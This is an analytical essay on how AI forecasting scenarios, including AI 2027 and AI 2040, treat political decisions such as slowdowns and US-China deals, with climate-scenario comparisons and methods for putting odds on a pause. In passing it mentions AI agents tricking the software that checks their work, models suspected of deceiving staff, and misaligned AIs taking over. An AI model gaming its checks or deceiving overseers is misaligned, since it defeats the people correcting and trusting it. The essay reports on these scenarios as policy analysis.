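All four estimates went up after a story about conflict. If people came to expect whatever they had just pictured, the estimates should have gone down. Perhaps the participants decided that such a frightening crisis would push governments into a deal. If so, the race ending could make some readers more hopeful about a slowdown. But with around 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce most of these differences, and the combined result only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.04).

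### Which of these effects should readers of AI 2027 expect?

The inflated odds that Tetlock found are the effect most likely to appear here, because they don't depend on which ending a reader finds more gripping. Both endings are long and detailed, while the futures without a vote get no chapters. Tetlock's findings, together with Tversky and Kahneman's, make it fairly likely that readers overestimate the chance of a dramatic vote in which a few people decide everything.

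How readers divide the odds between the two endings is much less certain. An even split pulls them towards 50%, the stated motive pulls them towards the slowdown vote, and memorable images pull them towards the race ending. Prior opinions probably matter more than any of these, at least for experts, if Field's participants are typical. The effects should be strongest among newcomers who read only one ending or only a summary, and most summaries cover only the ending in which everybody dies.

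Researchers could test much of this with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could give four groups the story up to the vote, then show one group the race ending, another the slowdown ending, a third both and the last neither. Everyone would estimate the chance that the committee slows AI development and the chance that any government does so before superintelligence. If the standard deviation of the answers were about 25 percentage points, roughly 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. A fifth group could read both endings and a third in which China wins. If that group thought an American slowdown more likely than the readers of two endings did, they would probably be basing their estimates on the number of endings.

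## How do other AI scenarios handle political turning points?

Nobody has a model that predicts what governments will do about AI, so scenario writers have to choose political outcomes some other way. AI 2027 depicts both results of a vote. Other writers have committed to a single prediction, arranged several futures in a grid, or listed the policies open to governments. In 2026, members of the AI 2027 team wrote a story in which the American president follows their advice.

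### A single prediction

*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo posted in 2021, has no branches. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He had meant to continue until AI overtook people, but lost his nerve and published what he had.

Kokotajlo's best political prediction was that the United States would impose sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, which it did in October 2022. He also expected the internet to break up into separate territories with their own censors and propaganda, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right. Online politics is divided in 2026, but both sides still mostly use the same large platforms. Predictions in a single story are easy to check because the writer has to commit to one version of events. But readers can't tell which predictions the writer thought were close calls,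 and Kokotajlo's story stops before any government has to decide what to do about a dangerous AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the American government to start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that researchers from the leading companies would move to a secure site and that Congress would help pay for enormous amounts of computing power. He thought the arrangement might look more like the Defense Department's dealings with its contractors than formal nationalisation.

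Aschenbrenner's main argument is that officials won't leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understand what it could do. He compares their likely reaction to the early weeks of Covid, when governments went from doing very little to shutting down much of ordinary life. In AI 2027, published ten months later, the president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it. Both outcomes are believable, and since two people who had worked at the same AI company disagreed about such a large step, readers probably shouldn't be very confident in either forecast. Aschenbrenner also thought a government project was necessary, and the match between his prediction and his preference is a reason to discount the prediction a little.

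The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AIs also follows one line, with a presidential order in place of the committee's vote.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios, each of which splits into two. The team used a systematic method to choose the scenarios, then filled them in using its own judgement and structured feedback from an independent group of experts. It also talked informally with other scenario writers, including the AI Futures Project.

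In this kind of method, writers pick a few large uncertainties, treat each one as an axis, and place their scenarios far apart so that together they cover much of the space. They include a future because it differs from the others, even if it is much less likely. CFG admits that its dimensions aren't precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. Approximate positions are good enough to avoid five versions of the same story, but readers can't use the distances between scenarios to estimate how likely each one is.

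One of the five, CFG's "Plateau", shows how the splits work. By 2026 AI developers run short of useful data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and Europe builds on freely available models. By 2027 the most interesting progress is in small, cheap models that run locally. In 2029 the scenario splits into two continuations, "A Bright Winter" and "Decentralised Mayhem". In the first, slower and more decentralised AI brings resilience, trust and wide access.

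In this scenario, politics changes in response to a technical limit. The 2029 split is about how a decentralised technology affects society, so it doesn't depend on anything like two committee members changing their minds. This is probably closer to how most political change happens, but less useful to an official who wants to know which decision to get right.

AI progress didn't stall in 2026 as it does in "Plateau". That hardly counts against the set of five scenarios, because "Plateau" was chosen to cover slow progress and was always going to look wrong if progress was fast. But it also means that events can't do much to show whether the method works. Readers who spread their odds evenly would give each scenario 20% only because there are five.

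### A list of policies

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher take governments' choices as their starting point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that MIRI published in 2025. They describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

- Governments regulate lightly, much as they do today.
- The United States runs a national project, races ahead and tries to gain control over AI development everywhere.
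- Countries hold one another back by sabotage or the threat of it.
- Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and later agree to use them.

Barnett and Scher favour the last course, which they call "Off Switch and Halt". They think each of the others carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The agenda is meant to direct research, so they list questions under each course that researchers would need to answer.

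The off switch proposal separates two political decisions that AI 2027 combines: whether to create the legal powers, institutions and technology needed for a halt, and whether to order one. A government could prepare for a halt years before it agreed that AI was dangerous enough to justify one. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee can slow OpenBrain down but cannot ensure that DeepCent slows down too, which gives the less worried members their best argument against slowing down. If the United States and China had built an off switch in 2026, the committee's ten members would have faced a much easier choice.

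Readers can use the agenda to think about what would follow from a policy, but it doesn't say how likely governments are to adopt that policy.

### The president's choice in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, recommends a course too, but it also tells the story of a government taking it. Thomas Larsen led the project and had the final say on its content. His co-authors were Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean from the AI 2027 team, Brendan Halstead, and Ryan Greenblatt. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes the story and its supplements in detail.

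This scenario starts from a slower forecast than AI 2027, in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2030 unless somebody intervenes. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 the datacenters under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029, about a year before AI can take over its own development, the new president has to decide what to do.

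The president can keep racing, slow American companies down a little, sabotage China's AI programme, seek a worldwide shutdown, or negotiate a slowdown that each country can check. Larsen's team calls the last option Plan A. The obvious objection to any slowdown, which also comes up in AI 2027's committee, is that China will keep racing. In Plan A the president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation, and China accepts.

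Because the two governments don't trust each other, they begin with a crude measure that is easy to check, pausing all new training runs but letting companies keep running their existing models. The big datacenter owners and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, starting with anyone who has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Each side sends inspectors to the other and fits its datacenters with devices that would reveal a training run. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined.

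Research restarts in 2030 at a pace that regulators can follow. Companies have to publish almost everything about how they train their AIs, but not the trained models. This lets rivals and outside scientists spot dangerous work. It also helps other companies and countries catch up, so no single group controls the only powerful AI. In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again to work on alignment. They resume in 2040 and advance carefully to superintelligence.

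A deal like this could make things worse if it collapsed, because both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that the plan tries to prevent this by having America build its new datacenters in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. If the deal breaks down, each side can seize or destroy the other's datacenters without firing missiles at the other's home territory. Chips could also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working.

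Tom Davidson, who researches AI strategy, doubts that the threat of destroying datacenters would deter cheating as well as nuclear weapons deter war, a concern Rodriguez put to Kokotajlo. A country that destroyed its rival's datacenters would expect to lose its own, and because much of its economy would depend on them by then, it might let a violation pass. Kokotajlo accepts this for violations that are only somewhat frightening, but expects governments to act if they believe they are about to lose everything. That seems right, though most difficult cases would probably be ambiguous. Davidson would rather restrict new datacenters and let algorithms improve, which Kokotajlo calls a very reasonable alternative.

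Voters in the story also have a reason to like the deal. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and permit fees for computing power and robots fund a $45,000 dividend for every American adult, which rises to about $1 million by 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth science fantasy. If he is right, the technical part of the deal could still work, but politicians would have much less to offer people who had lost their jobs.

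### Who has to behave believably?

Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of Plan A, explains its central rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and try to get around the deal when it suits them. Readers can therefore use the story to consider whether China would accept such an offer and whether the deal could survive cheating, but not whether an American president would make the offer, because the writers assumed that one would.

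Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. So the assumption that the United States wants one covers the harder half of the problem. This is reasonable in a recommendation addressed to Americans, since advice is about what would happen if people followed it. But a reader convinced that China would agree still knows little about whether there will be a deal.

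One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that an America that makes only good decisions was "so fantastic, that small problems don't matter". The reader also pointed out that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could put this deal together. The question matters because a president with a reputation for being tough on China could win support for mutual inspections much more easily than one whose opponents call them weak.

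America's wisdom also has limits in the story. In 2032 the dividend averages only $1,200 for people outside the United States, a gap the team calls "a concession to political reality". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would want foreigners to get more, and eventually the same as Americans. He says readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. This rule is sensible but isn't easy to apply, because wise and grudging decisions can appear on the same page. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that many people struggled to tell which parts were aims and which were there for realism. Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, made the same criticism and called the result "selective optimism".

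The writers hold China to a stricter standard. In the story, its leaders are already worried about unemployment, social disruption and rogue AI, and about what America might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Kokotajlo believes that real Chinese leaders currently think time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He doesn't expect them to want a deal while they hold both views. They might change their minds if they saw enough accidents, or if they concluded that America's lead in computing power would last until superintelligence arrived. Even then, chip smuggling could obstruct a deal, because Chinese officials can't prove that they aren't hiding chips if they don't know where all their country's chips are.

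Larsen's team estimates that if China cheated on the deal by running a secret project, the project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The team concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might join and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America down whether or not the secret project succeeded. This is a fair point about motives, but the deal would also slow China's main AI companies, and a secret project that lost would gain China nothing beyond the delay.

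Political resistance in other countries gets less attention. thezvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacenters, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo replies that diplomats could find another host. They might, but the datacenters have to be somewhere the rival can reach and their owner can't easily defend, so few countries may be willing.

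Writing the plan as a story improved it. The team wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. The team could easily have missed that step if it had written a list of recommendations instead.

The good decisions also have to last. A deal signed in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten compares it with the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo recalls about two tabletop exercises in which countries limited computing power without making research transparent. After a few years, they had learned little about alignment. A new administration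 then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

### The plans the president turns down

Larsen's team also wrote short scenarios for the other options. In Plan B the president merges the work of the major American AI companies into one project under presidential control, and gives other countries the choice of joining or becoming adversaries. Cyberattacks on China's AI programme lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and moving closer to war.

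Plan C begins with a promise of strong regulation and a year of talks. The leading American company pauses for a while, but its rivals catch up and research speeds up again. The scenario then refers readers to AI 2027's slowdown ending. In Plan D, the president promises light regulation and the companies race. AI automates coding in early 2030, superintelligence arrives about a year later, and the scenario refers readers to the race ending.

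The turning point between these plans is clearer than the vote in AI 2027, which the scenario doesn't explain. In Plans B and C, the United States talks to China, but the talks fail because Washington refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American datacenters. In Plan A, Washington lets them in. Readers can look for early signs of that decision, such as officials discussing inspections or paying for the equipment, but AI 2027 offers no similar signs for its vote.

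In Plan S, a new president says "We do not need to build god" and asks for a worldwide halt. China agrees, and by the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power. The team is sympathetic to this plan but expects it to collapse, perhaps within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment made in that time. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The author added that the short scenarios have less detail and that some end without a definite outcome. Readers can't fairly compare the two plans by how convincing their stories feel, because only Plan A's shows how its problems are solved.

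Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement complained that the team had ignored the simplest option, a government takeover of the AI companies, arguing that the legal powers exist and that candidates competing to sound bold about AI would soon propose it. The complaint is only partly right, because Plan B includes something very like a takeover, but combines it with a campaign of sabotage against China. None of the options covers a president who nationalises the companies mainly because voters dislike them and has no particular plan for China. That seems like a real gap, given what Aschenbrenner expected.

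### How likely is Plan A?

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) repeat the team's 5–20% odds for Plan A or something like it, and Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if that happens. If his 15% applies across the team's whole range, the chance of getting something like Plan A and avoiding total catastrophe is about 4% to 17%.

A supplement by Lifland also gives estimates for the other plans, which Hamamoto reports as follows. The third column shows the range of odds across five of the six authors, and the last column shows Lifland's median estimate for a plan that starts in early 2029.

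| Plan | What happens | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slowdown agreed with China, with checks and transparent research | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotage of China's programme | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | American regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading company slows down without new regulation | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
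| S | Halt for at least a few years | Counted under "other" | Not given |

The two ranges for Plan A differ, probably because they describe different things. The supplement's version requires total research transparency, which Kokotajlo considers the least likely part of the plan. A deal that relied on ordinary government auditors instead might still count as "something like it".

The estimates of the danger also differ somewhat. In the supplement, individual authors give Plan A a 70–81% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which leaves a 19–30% chance of one. Kokotajlo's 15% is lower than any of these, perhaps because he had a better implementation in mind or doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact figures, so the gap between plans matters more than the exact percentages.

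All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, Lifland 25%, and the others around 30%. No kind of slowdown can happen if Plan D does, so Larsen can give a slowdown at most 50% and Lifland at most 75%. Plan D leads to AI 2027's race ending and Plan C to its slowdown ending, but these percentages aren't odds for the Oversight Committee's vote. The plans begin with a president's decision in 2029, and neither requires the committee to exist.

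Plan A can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely. On Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost five points. Kokotajlo also argues that what is politically possible changes quickly, noting that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model. This shows that a government can change direction fast, but restricting one American company is much easier than letting Chinese inspectors into all of them.

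The team has changed its mind about the order of events. Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China, and by late July Kokotajlo wished the story had started with American regulation. He now thinks that would be more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restrained its own companies. American regulation would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. In August the team published tentative proposals along these lines, including a rule that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on serving customers. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that cutting the share of computing power spent on AI research from about half to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

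The president's bold offer to China is the main turning point of the story, but its authors would no longer recommend quite the same offer. Revising a forecast like this within a month would be embarrassing. The plan is a recommendation, however, and the revision is closer to what they wanted, because they published it partly to find out what was wrong with it.

### What a reader can take from each design

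| Work | Design | What settles the political turning point | Odds of the political event | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | One story | The writer's best guess, year by year | None | What one forecaster found most plausible in 2021 |
| *Situational Awareness* | One prediction | An argument that officials won't leave superintelligence to companies | None | Why a national project might happen |
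| CFG's scenarios | Five scenarios, two endings each | The need to cover very different futures | None | Which futures to prepare for, but not which to expect |
| MIRI's research agenda | Four policies | Whichever course governments take | None | What risks follow from each policy |
| AI 2027 | One story, two endings | A vote that the authors wrote both ways | None | How each decision could play out |
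| *AI 2040* | One recommended story with short alternatives | A president who follows the authors' advice, and rivals who follow their interests | 3–15% for Plan A, or 5–20% for something like it | How a deal could work if an American president wanted one |

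## Can a political fork be given a probability?

It is easy to give a probability for the Oversight Committee's vote but hard to make it better than a guess. Climate researchers, whose scenarios also depend on what governments do, have argued for 25 years about whether they can do better than a guess. Their most influential set of scenarios was published without probabilities, as AI 2027 was.

### Forty scenarios without odds

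In 2000 the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams built them around four storylines, which differed in how far the world globalises and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. None of the scenarios included new climate policies. The panel described them all as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

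According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US government's Climate Change Science Program, one of the six main scenarios had the world emitting 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 and another had it emitting 5.2 billion. Someone planning a sea wall would want to know which to expect. The scenario team called the six "equally sound" and said this didn't mean equally likely, but it never explained what it did mean.

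The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities to decide how to respond to a risk, and that they will invent their own if experts don't supply any. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) includes one of his examples, that telling a policymaker a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without saying how likely it is.

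That July, two members of the scenario team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. According to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), they argued that social systems are fundamentally different from the ones natural scientists study. How strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide is a physical fact, even if nobody knows it exactly, but how much coal people will burn in 2080 depends on decisions they haven't made yet. On this view, expert odds would only disguise ignorance. Schneider answered that natural and social scientists both often have to estimate odds for things they can't measure.

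Schneider seems right that human choices can be assigned probabilities, since demographers routinely forecast how many children people will have. But a birth rate averages millions of decisions, while the committee's vote in AI 2027 is one decision by ten people. Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply is therefore a stronger argument against assigning a probability to AI 2027's fork than it was against assigning probabilities to emissions.

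His prediction about users came true within weeks. Later that July, two climate scientists who needed odds for future warming treated every scenario as equally likely. Many other researchers picked two or three of the 40.

Users of a later set of scenarios made a different mistake. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, complained that people were presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case scenario, as "business as usual", which made an extreme future look like the expected one. They wanted more realistic baselines and best-estimate odds. Other researchers replied that a single set of odds could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty.

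### What happened when somebody asked the experts

Ho and colleagues asked climate specialists to compare ranges of emissions rather than state probabilities directly. They divided emissions in 2100 into six ranges and showed each expert all 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the expert moved a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers converted the 15 ratios into a set of probabilities, which the expert could then correct. These probabilities always add up to 100%, so the method can't produce totals like the 158% that Philip Tetlock got from his political experts.

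The researchers ran three studies at professional meetings and got usable answers from 66 people. Most of these experts didn't consider the ranges equally likely. Only three gave a central estimate of 104 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or more if climate policy stayed mild. The highest of the figures from 2000 given above, 30 billion tonnes of carbon, equals about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Giving that scenario the same weight as the others therefore meant disagreeing with nearly all of these experts.

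In the second and third studies, participants also gave estimates that assumed governments would carry out the policies agreed in Paris in 2015. The middle estimate of the ten experts in the second study fell from 71 to 57 billion tonnes, and 16 of the 18 in the third study lowered theirs. They were estimating the effects of the policies and didn't have to say how likely governments were to carry them out, which is the part that resembles the committee's vote.

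The experts disagreed widely. In the first study, the middle half of their central estimates spanned a range of 37 billion tonnes, more than twice the effect of the Paris policies in the second. Some people declined to take part because they thought putting odds on scenarios was problematic, so the results leave out the method's firmest critics. The estimates that assumed mild policies may never be checked, because governments could adopt stricter ones.

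The IPCC still does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, although its authors have opinions about how likely they are. In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 211 of those authors about the likelihood of different outcomes. The AI 2027 team is in a similar position.

As a compromise, Van Vuuren and colleagues proposed giving odds within each storyline but not to the storyline itself. They ran an energy model 750 times with varying inputs and found that, without climate policy, emissions over the century could total 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it forecasts dates on the assumption that nobody slows AI down. This is an honest way to present a model, but it doesn't help estimate the odds of the vote.

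A more recent method does assign probabilities to policy. In *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026) start from economists' estimates of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which imply how strict policy should be. They then adjust for the persistent gap between what economists recommend and what governments do. AI researchers could use the same method, but they have no comparable record of expert advice and government responses from which to measure the gap.

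### Could publishing the odds change the vote?

Officials can read a forecast of their own decision and may change the decision in response, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this kind of behaviour "largely intractable in the context of prediction".

*Global-Change Scenarios* gives less weight to the risk that a forecast will change the outcome it predicts. It argues that a forecast of world emissions would do this only if it strongly influenced its readers and they strongly influenced emissions. That is less reassuring for AI 2027, because in the story ten people decide what happens to Agent-4, and the American vice president has read the scenario. *Global-Change Scenarios* also argues that a scenario without odds can influence people, because publishing it implies that it is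 plausible. This is a good reason to doubt that AI 2027 avoided the problem by leaving out a probability.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to the forecast. Suppose a slowdown would have a 60% chance if the published forecast were 0%, and each ten points added to the forecast would lower the real chance by five points because worried people would relax. Publishing 60% would then lower the real chance to 30%, but a published forecast of 40% would be accurate because the real chance would also be 40%.

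Forecasting is harder if committee members want to be on the winning side. Either of two forecasts, perhaps 20% or 80%, might then come true, and a forecaster who chose one would help choose the outcome. In practice nobody knows how the members would react, so nobody could do either calculation with much confidence.

The answer also depends on who is reading. *Global-Change Scenarios* separates decisions made by a scenario's users from those made by everybody else. A European official can treat the American vote as an uncertain event and plan for both results. The president can't, because a 70% chance that he will slow AI down gives him no reason to do it. If he did nothing because a slowdown seemed likely, he would be relying on a decision he hadn't made.

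### Forecasting the decision after a trigger

The most direct method is to ask experts or a crowd how likely a government is to act after a particular event, with "act" clearly defined. One objection to giving detailed scenarios probabilities is that nobody can say where one scenario ends and the next begins. *Global-Change Scenarios* finds the case for probabilities weakest for complex stories and strongest for a single measurable quantity. The committee's vote is much closer to such a quantity than the story around it is.

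CFG has a definition of an AI treaty that forecasters could use almost unchanged. It requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI above some threshold. A deal between only the United States and China wouldn't count, and neither would the Oversight Committee's vote.

CFG used this treaty as one of nine yes-or-no inputs to its scenarios, which allow 512 combinations. Its team then used judgement to discard some of them. It dropped one with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policymakers. So the share of CFG's scenarios with a treaty isn't the probability of a treaty. CFG also notes that a public backlash would make a treaty more likely, but it doesn't estimate by how much, as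 a forecast with a trigger would.

The closest forecasts from 2025 and 2026 include Manifold's 9% for Chinese nationalisation and *AI 2040*'s 3–15% for its recommended deal with China. These forecasts aren't conditional on a trigger such as a leak, so a reader can't work out from them what would happen after one.

A better question might be, "If a major newspaper reports before 2028 that staff at a leading AI company suspect its best model of deceiving them, will the American government order the company to stop using it within 90 days?" The question is void if no newspaper reports this. If the chance of such a report were 20%, four out of five questions like this would never be scored, and forecasters would learn very little about their accuracy. They could practise on questions with smaller triggers, such as the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026.

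The slider method could help here too. Suppose an expert thinks that after a leak, carrying on is three times as likely as a voluntary slowdown by the company, and a voluntary slowdown is twice as likely as a government order. These answers imply that carrying on is six times as likely as an order, but when asked directly, the expert says four times. Ho and colleagues' method finds the probabilities that best fit all three answers, which are about 62% for carrying on, 24% for a voluntary slowdown and 14% for an order. It also shows how inconsistent the expert's answers were, which you couldn't tell from a single stated probability.

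A conditional probability, such as the chance of a slowdown given a leak, can be misleading as advice. Employees may leak mainly when they think somebody in government will listen. A slowdown could then follow 40% of leaks, even though a leak at a random moment would lead to one much less often. A would-be whistleblower should consider the lower probability.

Publishing these odds has a mixed effect. A company that saw a high figure might guard its memos better, which would make a leak less likely but not necessarily change what happens after one. But committee members could also read the figure just before voting, and no other method gives them a number so directly about their own decision. Organisers could instead collect the forecasts privately and publish them after the vote. They could still score the forecasters, but nobody could have used the odds to prepare.

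### What governments did after earlier alarms

A second approach is to count. If governments imposed a halt after a certain share of past technological alarms, that share is a starting point for the next one. There are some obvious candidates:

- In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and the next year a conference recommended resuming most of them under safety rules.
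- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.
- After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors within days and decided to give up nuclear power, while the United States kept its reactors running.
- From 2014 to 2017 the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.
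- When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States followed two days later.

A strict judge might count only the aircraft and the German reactors as binding halts, while a generous one might count all five. Likewise, the Trump administration's order against deploying a Claude model counts only if "halt" covers deployment as well as training.

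The list is also biased towards alarms that led to something, because people remember those. Suppose a researcher finds ten alarms, three of which led to a halt. The rate is 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. If the researcher then searches the archives and finds 20 forgotten alarms that led to nothing, the rate drops to 10%.

Most of these cases also lack the committee's main difficulty, which is a rival that could gain a military advantage by carrying on. Germany, for example, gave no rival such an advantage by closing its reactors. Only the pause in nuclear testing involved such a rival, and that pause broke down in less than three years. A single case can't support a base rate, but this one is probably more informative about a deal over AI than the other four put together.

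The problem of publication affects old cases less, since no official in 1958 had read a forecast about AI. But officials do study precedents, and a president who has read about 1961 may demand inspections before agreeing to anything. That president could then do better than the record suggests.

### A pause that arrives at random

A third approach adds politics to the takeoff model as a random event with a stated yearly probability. In each simulated month, a random draw determines whether a binding pause begins. If the yearly chance is 10%, the monthly chance is about 0.9%. A pause stops or slows AI progress for a set period. Running the model thousands of times gives a range of dates that includes political delays.

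If the chance of a pause is 10% each year, the chance of three years without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance of at least one pause is therefore about 27%.

| Yearly chance of a binding pause | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

Doubling the yearly rate nearly doubles the three-year probability, so a modest disagreement about the rate matters a lot. Kokotajlo gave the *AI 2040* plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. If he meant the period from July 2026 to the end of 2029, that implies a yearly rate of roughly 1.5–6%. The rate for any binding pause should be higher, because that plan is only one kind of binding pause.

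The length of takeoff can affect the chance of a pause even more than the annual rate does. At a 10% annual rate, the chance is 11% if takeoff lasts 13 months, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The chance is under 3% if takeoff lasts three months and 65% if it lasts ten years. A forecaster who considers these three durations equally likely should put the chance at 26%, more than twice the figure for 13 months. This is a good reason to include the pause in the simulation instead of adjusting the median date afterwards.

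The average delay can also mislead. If each run has at most one pause, lasting a year, a 27% chance of a pause adds about three months to the average arrival date. But 73% of runs have no delay, and the rest are delayed by a full year.

A constant rate also hides how much a political event changes the chance of a pause, which is what readers of AI 2027 most want to know. Suppose there is a one in six chance of a major AI scandal each year, a 40% chance of a pause in a year with a scandal and a 4% chance in a year without one. The average is still 10% a year and the three-year chance is still 27%, but neither figure shows that a pause is ten times as likely in a year with a scandal. To represent the fork, a modeller would need both rates and would have to get them from one of the first two methods.

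The rate should also change as time passes. Someone who thinks 5% and 20% are equally plausible should start with an average of 12.5%. After three years without a pause, the lower rate looks more likely, and the average falls to about 10.6%. It might reasonably rise again if AI had become much more alarming.

Publication undermines a calculation based on a yearly rate less than it undermines a direct forecast of the vote. A 10% yearly rate implies a 27% chance over three years whatever readers do, so the arithmetic stays correct even if the rate turns out to be wrong. An official who can order a pause should replace the random event with two sets of runs, one with the pause and one without.

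### Deriving the race from trust

The fourth approach is to explain the choice instead of assigning it odds. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, uses game theory to model two firms competing to develop a dangerous technology. According to Jack Clark's summary in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, developing the technology, rather than using it, raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently reduce both firms' payoffs to zero.

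Each firm would rather stop after confirming that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first is gambling that its rival is rational and will stop too when it finds out. In this model, trust is each firm's confidence that the other is rational.

A much simpler game with invented payoffs shows why trust matters. Suppose a firm gets 100 if it and its rival both stop, 40 if both keep racing and 10 if it stops alone. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will follow is more than one in three, because at one in three stopping has an expected payoff of 40, the same as racing. If news travels slowly, the rival spends longer on dangerous work before it hears, so the value of both stopping might fall to 70. The firm would then need a chance of more than one in two.

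In the full model, both firms race until the disaster happens if trust is low. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small, and doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts that chance by about three quarters. At intermediate trust, the model has two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm would want to abandon alone. In one, both firms stop immediately, and in the other, both race until the disaster happens.

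Better monitoring doesn't always help. It makes stopping first safer, because the rival learns about it sooner, but it also reduces the disadvantage of waiting for the rival to stop. At intermediate trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, while a larger improvement makes an early stop possible again. A government that required companies to disclose a little more might be disappointed and wrongly conclude that disclosure doesn't work.

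The model improves on AI 2027's use of a 6–4 vote in both endings, because a reader can see what would have to change for the firms to stop. But it can't give the odds of the committee's vote. Someone would first have to measure how much OpenBrain and DeepCent trust each other, and if they trusted each other somewhat, the model would allow both endings.

The model also assumes that both firms know how the danger grows with the technology, which the committee members disagree about. It includes only two firms, while the real race has several, and neither firm in the model has to persuade a president or a divided board.

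At intermediate levels of trust, publishing odds could have an especially strong effect. A credible forecast that both firms would stop might give each the confidence to do so, while a pessimistic one might keep them racing. A modeller can at least represent this effect by treating the forecast as another factor that raises or lowers trust.

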